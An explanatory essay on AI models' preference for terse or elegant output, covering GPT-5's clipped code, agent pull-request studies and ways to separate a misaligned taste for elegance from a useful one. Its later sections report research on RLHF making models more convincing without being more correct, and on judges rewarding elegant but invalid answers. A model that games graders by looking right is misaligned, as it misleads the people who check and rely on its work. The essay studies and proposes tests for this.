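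*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's current guidance, still warns developers about this style. It includes a sample prompt that requires human-readable code and forbids the model to treat fewer lines, shorter variable names or dense one-liners as "substitutes for simplicity". Under the prompt, a code-golfed expression is too complex if it packs in many branches, conditions or hidden assumptions. The prompt also warns against unnecessary helper functions and abstractions, which can make code harder to follow even without adding branches.

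OpenAI says its sample prompts respond to behaviours it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models, so these models probably still write some terse code. However, OpenAI doesn't say how common terse code is, and it says that GPT-6.2 Astra writes better code than earlier models.

### Why was the code terse?

GPT-5's messages are long because OpenAI trained the model to give clear plans at the start of a task and regular updates along the way. Its terse code is harder to explain, and nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question.

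Cursor's instructions could have caused the terse code. The `verbosity` setting didn't, because the team noticed the terseness before lowering it. But Cursor had written parts of its prompt for earlier models, and one of those parts, an instruction to be thorough when gathering information, made GPT-5 search far too much on small tasks. An old request for brevity could have had a similarly exaggerated effect on code. A rule about messages might also affect code. For example, in its guide to GPT-5.1, OpenAI suggests limiting a coding agent's final message after a small change to at most one three-line snippet. Researchers could test this explanation by running GPT-5 on the same tasks without such instructions and checking whether the short names remain.

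Another possibility is pressure to save tokens. Long outputs are slow and expensive, so a developer might penalise them in training. A model that learned to keep its private reasoning short could then write code in the same clipped style. Similarly, OpenAI warns that shorthand from GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning can end up in the prose of its final answer.

Pressure to use fewer tokens doesn't explain single-letter names very well, though. A common word such as `count` usually takes one token, the same as `c`, so shortening it saves none. Dropping a comment or shortening `remaining_retry_count` does save tokens. Researchers could test the explanation by checking which names GPT-5 shortens. If it shortens one-token words as readily as long compound names, token pressure probably isn't the cause.

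The names look more like a habit from programming contests. Contestants write quickly, often use single letters, and throw the program away. Contest problems also come with tests, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. These tests give the same result whatever the variables are called. If this is the cause, the code should be tersest on tasks that resemble contest problems and clearer when the model edits a file that already has descriptive names. Comparing the model before and after its training on contest problems would give stronger evidence, but only OpenAI could do that.

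GPT-5 might also judge terse code to be better. To test this, researchers could show it pairs of programs it didn't write that do the same thing and differ only in their names and density, then ask which is better written. If it chose the readable version but still wrote terse code itself, habit would be the better explanation. If it chose the terse version, OpenAI could look for the source of that preference in the model's training rewards, as it did with the goblins. The source wouldn't necessarily be LLM judges, because the one that Moon and colleagues tested penalized single-letter names.

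The success of Cursor's prompt fits all of these explanations, because a clear instruction can override a habit, a mild taste or an earlier instruction. On the evidence so far, contest habits seem the most likely source of the single-letter names, but this is an inference from how the code looked.

### Shorter programs with longer functions

A larger program also needs a structure, and a model has more freedom in choosing one than in naming a variable. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 working programs without their source code, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The models could run each program and read its documentation but had no internet access. For each one, they had to write a program, in any language, that behaved the same way, and hidden tests compared the two. As of May 2026, no model had passed every test for any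 program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

To compare how models and people write code, Yang and colleagues kept the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests. The models' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals, and a median of 3 files instead of 15. They also had far fewer functions (named blocks of code), and those functions were longer. The table gives medians for four of the models. The medians for the originals differ between rows because each model succeeded on different programs.

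| Model | Functions in original | Functions in model's version | Lines per function in original | Lines per function in model's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The difference in total length doesn't show that the models were economical. A program that passes 75% of the tests may lack a quarter of the tested behaviour and perhaps more of the untested behaviour. Half of the attempts used a different language from the original, and Python, the models' most common choice, usually needs fewer lines than Rust, Go or C. The originals also had a median age of 7.9 years and a median of 22 contributors, so they probably contain code for situations that the tests don't cover.

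None of this easily explains the longer functions, since leaving out features and switching to Python should, if anything, make functions shorter. The models seem to have divided their programs less than people do. This makes a program harder to change, because a programmer has to understand more code before editing any of it.

It may still have been reasonable for this task, since the tests covered only behaviour and nobody was going to maintain the result. The structure may also follow from how the models worked rather than from what they prefer. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed an existing file. People often divide a long function only when they return to it, so a model that doesn't return to its code has fewer chances to divide it.

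Researchers could tell the models that a team will maintain the program for years and see whether the models organise it differently. They could also ask programmers to add the same feature to an original program and to a model's version that behaves the same way, then compare how long it takes and how many mistakes they make. If the model's version were as easy to change, its shortness would be a real advantage.

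### What maintainers accept

Maintainers of open-source software have to work with its structure and style. Contributors propose edits through *pull requests*, and the maintainers decide whether to merge them into the shared code. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged*, studied 8,106 pull requests in which AI agents tried to fix bugs. Maintainers merged 65.0% of them and closed 26.1% without merging, and the rest were still open. The merge rate ranged from 42.4% for GitHub Copilot to 81.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

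Alam and colleagues then read 326 of the unmerged requests and assigned each one a main reason for its failure. The most common were that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%), that the change failed tests (18.1%) and that the fix was wrong or incomplete (15.3%). None of their 12 categories is about style. Style may account for some of the 4.9% that maintainers rejected after review or the 4.0% they closed without explanation. Even so, poor style rarely seems to be the main reason an agent's bug fix isn't merged. Reviewers may not consider style when a fix doesn't work, and when a working fix is badly written they can ask for changes and merge it later.

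Style has more chance to matter when the code being judged has already passed its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment on such code using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Models try to resolve the issues, and automated tests check the results. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

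METR used this 68% to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, METR counts that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this correction, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Style accounts for only some of these rejections. The main reasons maintainers gave were that the patch didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional errors. In those cases, incorrect code had passed the tests.

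OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change. METR checked the failed patches in a small sample of 27 issues and found a valid one for only 1 issue.

The rejections for quality are more relevant to taste. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models in the study, which fits Cursor's complaint. But METR's category includes verbose code as well as terse code, so the result doesn't show that short names were the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality, so this weakness isn't permanent.

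The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, which is a reason not to treat one reviewer's opinion as the standard. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of their disagreement with earlier reviewers was probably over details.

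### After the merge

Maintainers can also merge code that they later regret. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran the code-checking program SonarQube before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They found 1,190 new issues, of which 1,059 were *code smells*, which don't break a program but can make it harder to maintain. The most common were repeated pieces of text, overly complex functions, and unused function inputs.

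These faults are nearly the opposite of code golf, since a golfer would remove the repetition and the unused inputs first, though the overly complex functions resemble the long ones in ProgramBench. Cynthia and colleagues conclude that agents frequently introduce such issues, but they found new issues in only 190 of the 1,210 fixes, about 16%. They also had no human fixes for comparison, so the study can't show whether agents write worse code than people.

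*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by coding agents with 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, maintainers reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Codex also wrote fewer lines over 120 characters than people did, which is some evidence against a habit of dense one-liners. The typical change by either Codex or a person had no comments. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code wrote more comments than people did.

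The study ends just before GPT-5's release, so it can't confirm or refute what Cursor noticed. Kraishan also points out that people may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks, which could partly explain Codex's low reversal rate.

Another way to judge code is to see how long it lasts before someone changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the analysis. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, it was changed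 sooner in only 3.

When a maintainer replaces `t` with `timeout`, a study of code survival can count the line as changed or ignore the edit because the program still does the same thing. Rahman and colleagues tried both and found that ignoring changes to names, values and formatting altered the size of the differences between agents and people but never their direction. This suggests that the results weren't due to clean-up of names and layout. Survival is an ambiguous sign of quality, since maintainers may leave a line alone because it is clear or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

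## How to tell a misaligned criterion from a useful one

If a model keeps writing elegant outputs and picks them when it acts as a judge, one could argue that its training went wrong. Graders can't tell at a glance whether an output is valid, so they respond partly to how it looks, and training teaches the model to produce that look. On this argument, the preference does little harm on ordinary problems, because elegant outputs are usually valid too. On harder or stranger problems, elegant outputs can be invalid, and a model guided by appearance will choose them anyway.

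### Does the taste show what training rewarded?

Training can reward appearance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The models are old, but the same effect can occur whenever graders run out of time to check answers.

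The argument infers a biased reward from a model's taste for elegance, which is much less secure than predicting the taste from the reward. A model can also pick up the taste from finished human text, or follow an instruction in its prompt. Such an instruction is one possible cause of GPT-5's terse code. Suppose that 95% of models trained with a style-biased grader would write elegantly, and so would 90% of those trained with a sound one. Elegant writing would then multiply the odds that a model's grader was biased by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

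Models also have tastes that nobody is likely to have rewarded on purpose. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities. The models picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. When only one of two names began with a vowel, four of the models picked it about three-quarters of the time. So a stable preference between acceptable options is weak evidence of what a grader was looking for.

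The last step of the argument, that the model will fail when elegance and validity conflict, assumes that its preference for elegance is strong enough to override validity. A model that discards invalid outputs and then picks the most elegant of the rest also prefers elegant outputs, but it doesn't fail in this way.

### What can be said for the taste

Evaluators often want elegance. The olympiad competitors whom Mishra and colleagues surveyed gave it as one of their main reasons for finding a problem interesting. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) denies that elegance and economy are "ornaments added to proof after correctness has been secured". If that is right, a model with no preference for elegance would be misaligned. But this justifies preferring elegance only among valid proofs. Petrov and colleagues say that elegant-looking incorrect proofs have no mathematical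 value, and few mathematicians would disagree.

A better defence of preferring elegant outputs is that elegance can be evidence of validity when a judge can't check every step. Support for this is mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared correct and incorrect proofs in a very sparse logical system. Most models' correct proofs were about as long as the shortest correct one, while some models' incorrect proofs were much shorter than that and others' were much longer. A judge could therefore treat unusually short or long proofs as suspect, but a judge that always preferred the shorter proof would reward some incorrect ones.

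The value of such a cue also depends on where the outputs come from. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets. The response that judges found more concise was labeled better 78% of the time in a dataset whose labels came from a benchmark's own criteria, but only 34% of the time in one labeled by an AI.

Training can also make elegance useless as a sign of validity. Suppose that 80% of valid proofs look elegant and only 40% of invalid ones do. An elegant look then doubles the odds that a proof is valid. If training for elegance raises both figures to 95%, an elegant look is no longer evidence of validity. It may therefore be reasonable for a mathematician to trust elegance in colleagues' proofs, but not in proofs from a model trained for mathematicians' approval.

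An elegant wrong answer may also be the best the model could do. Shah and colleagues attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the model could have achieved the right one. They count a model as capable of a task if it does the task well after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few examples. So if a model offers the spot check of the odd-number theorem but writes the induction when asked for a rigorous proof, it had the ability to prove the theorem.

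*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and scores them with an internal reward model. Better predictions reduce the system's incompetent mistakes, but they also help it pursue the wrong goal if its internal scores are biased. Similarly, elegant errors caused by limited ability should become rarer as models get better at mathematics, but those caused by a wrong criterion may become more convincing.

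### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

A misaligned preference for elegance could arise in two ways. The grader may have rewarded some elegant but invalid outputs (goal misspecification), as did the reward models that gave higher scores to concise wrong answers. Or the grader may have been sound, but the model still learned to pursue elegance (goal misgeneralization).

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how a model can learn the form of a good answer instead of its purpose. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns in a sum and then gave the answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before it answered 8. The sample dialogues were correct, but all of them contained questions. A model that has seen valid proofs only in elegant form could similarly treat elegance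 as the goal.

To help tell whether a preference for elegance comes from a faulty reward or from misgeneralization, developers can take a model's elegant but invalid outputs and score them with the grader used to train it. If they score higher than plain valid outputs, the reward is wrong, and further training should make such errors more common. If they score lower, the reward was right in these cases, and the model either generalized wrongly from its training or couldn't do better. A misgeneralized preference for elegance should also cause errors mainly on problems unlike those in training.

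Shah and colleagues also showed that more varied training can fix misgeneralization. They trained a simple agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, which it could protect itself from by collecting shields. It was rewarded for collecting apples but not shields. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always nearby, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained with the same reward on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. However, more varied proof problems wouldn't help if the grader accepted neat but invalid proofs, because it could reward such proofs on the new problems too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can occur together, so a developer who has fixed the grader should still check what the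 model learned.

### Five tests

Developers can examine the training process, but outsiders can usually observe only the model's behaviour. Five kinds of test can help outsiders narrow down the possible explanations for that behaviour.

Researchers can start with choices between equally valid outputs, such as the induction and the picture with its explanatory sentence. These choices show whether the model has a preference and whether evaluators share it. They can't show whether the model would give up validity for elegance, because both outputs are valid.

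Choices between validity and elegance, such as the plain induction against the spot check, are more informative. A model that picks the spot check may have missed the gap in it, so the researchers should point out the gap and ask again. If the model switches, it probably hadn't noticed the gap or was using elegance as evidence. If it acknowledges the gap but still calls the spot check the better proof, it is giving up validity. Some models agree with whatever they are told, so the researchers should also falsely claim that the induction has a gap, to see whether the model disagrees.

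The researchers can then change the reader or the purpose. A model with useful taste should give a beginner more detail and choose clearer names in code that a team will maintain. A model that writes the same compressed proof for everyone has a habit or a fixed preference that doesn't serve all its readers. But a change of context can also shift a model's preferences for no good reason. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which people use a model reshapes its preferences, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds that choices between tasks depend on the character the model is playing. The researchers should therefore also change something irrelevant, such as the reader's name, and check that the model's choices stay the same.

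Telling a model to ignore style tests how firmly its taste is fixed. If the model then judges by validity alone, its taste was a default that users can switch off. If elegance still affects its verdicts on correctness, the model either can't separate the two or isn't following the instruction. Higher accuracy after the instruction doesn't prove that it worked as intended. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a short list of the criteria that mattered most in each dataset, and all four became more accurate. But the criteria that best explained the smallest judge's choices moved slightly further from the intended ones, so it had become more accurate for some other reason.

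The remaining test compares experts' quick ratings with their judgments after careful checking. If a model's choices match the quick ratings but not the careful ones, it has learned what impresses people rather than what they would endorse on reflection. Automated graders show how large the difference can be. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that a grader without reference material scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average. It gave one flawed proof 7 points and called it "essentially correct", while the same kind of grader with reference material found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point.

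Popular votes can't replace the careful check. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French website where people compare chatbots' answers, describes an earlier attempt to correct a vote-based ranking for style. The correction changed the ranking, but the researchers couldn't tell whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Careful checking could settle this, because a preference that reflects quality should remain afterward.

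### How much elegance makes up for an error?

Choices that pit validity against elegance also make it possible to measure the trade-off. A simple model of a judge's choice between outputs A and B is

log-odds of choosing A = a × (difference in validity) + b × (difference in elegance)

where validity is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, and elegance is in standard deviations. The researchers can estimate both weights from choices. If the judge picks the valid output in 95% of pairs that are equally elegant, then a = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 3. If it picks the more elegant output in 65% of equally valid pairs that are one standard deviation apart, then b = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.6.

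The judge is equally likely to choose an invalid output or a valid one when the invalid output is a/b standard deviations more elegant. With these weights, that lead is 3/0.6 = 5 standard deviations, which almost never happens. If the judge instead picks the more elegant output 82% of the time, b is about 1.5 and the lead needed falls to 2 standard deviations. The table shows how often each judge would choose the invalid output when exactly one of the two is valid and elegance follows a normal distribution.

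| Weight on elegance (b) | Lead in elegance that offsets invalidity | Errors if valid and invalid outputs are equally elegant on average | Errors if invalid outputs are one standard deviation more elegant on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 5 standard deviations | 6% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 2 standard deviations | 14% | 29% |

The last column matters because invalid proofs often look simpler than valid ones. A modest preference for elegance raises this judge's error rate only slightly when elegance is unrelated to validity, but doubles it when the wrong answers are the more elegant ones.

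A low value of a/b may mean that the judge's criterion is misaligned because it puts too much weight on elegance, or only that the judge is bad at spotting errors, which lowers the value of a. Telling the judge whether each proof passes Lean would separate these explanations. If the judge only needed help with checking, it should then choose the valid proof nearly every time. If it values elegance more than validity, it should still choose some invalid proofs.

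The formula also gives elegance the same weight in every pair, which is wrong for a judge that applies a correctness filter. Such a judge might have a b of 1.5 when both outputs are valid and 0 when only one is. Anyone who measured b only on pairs where both outputs are valid and then used the table would predict errors that the judge never makes. The researchers should therefore estimate b separately for the two kinds of pair.

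### What studies of models' choices have found

Researchers have used repeated choices to measure many other preferences. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, drawing on 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question several times with the options in each order, and gave each option a *utility*, a score that varies randomly around an average. A model's preferences are coherent if these scores predict its new choices well, and larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options.

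*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that a single ranking underlies a model's choices. Suppose a judge ranks three proofs by rigour (A, B, C), clarity (B, C, A) or surprise (C, A, B), each a third of the time. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No single score per proof can produce this pattern, however noisy the score is. Such a judge would have no fixed trade-off between elegance and validity, and fitting the formula to its choices would give only an average of its different standards.

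Other critics doubt that the choices are stable enough to interpret. Blumer and colleagues asked the models about each pair in 50 similar wordings and found that small changes could make a preference appear or disappear, usually for no obvious reason. The order of the options could matter more than the options themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), superficial changes to a survey's format often shifted models' answers more than real cultural differences shift people's. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds large inconsistencies but doesn't conclude that the judgments are useless. Because people are inconsistent too, it recommends checking whether models are more inconsistent than the people they stand in for.

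Random instability in a model's choices averages out when each comparison is repeated with many wordings and in both orders, and studies of taste have started to take such precautions. *Style over Story* (2025), which measures models' preferences in fiction, shuffles 200 possible requirements for a story and repeats the experiment under five sets of instructions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), on models' taste in films, cites evidence that combining many pairwise choices gives a more reliable ranking than direct ratings.

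Even a model that chooses consistently may not act on its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated models' utilities from their choices, and those utilities predicted at least 85% of new choices in every case. The models then produced work for a contest. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. The study concludes that these preferences didn't act as incentives. A model that picks elegant proofs in a test might likewise make no special effort to write them.

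Cao and colleagues come closest to the trade-off test. Their judges said which response in each pair was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, and the researchers estimated how strongly each attribute predicted the overall choice. On a scale where the average attribute scores 1, final-answer correctness scored 3.94, clarity 1.56 and conciseness 1.29. Each judge's weights were reproducible, but they varied from judge to judge. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

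Correctness had about three times the weight of conciseness, which is reassuring, but this ratio doesn't show how much validity the judges would give up for elegance. Elegance wasn't one of the 87 attributes. The scores measure the size of a weight, not its direction, so a judge that dislikes conciseness raises the figure as much as one that likes it. The researchers also used only the judges' verdicts on which response was more concise, not on how large the difference was. "Correctness" here is the judge's own opinion. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time, even though the researchers counted only opinions that stayed the same when the order was reversed. Some judges that chose a polished wrong answer probably believed it was right.

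None of these studies measured elegance against validity directly. Petrov and colleagues asked people which proofs were more elegant, but they didn't use the answers to rate models. A direct test could start with valid proofs that people have ranked for elegance and make a flawed copy of each by breaking one step. A model would then choose between the proofs in every possible pair, in both orders and many wordings, with and without Lean's verdict. The proofs should be new, because *What makes a theorem interesting?* warns that a language model may be judging its memory of a famous result instead of the result itself. People would also have to rate the flawed copies for elegance before looking for errors, since many mathematicians would refuse to call a proof elegant once they had found an error.
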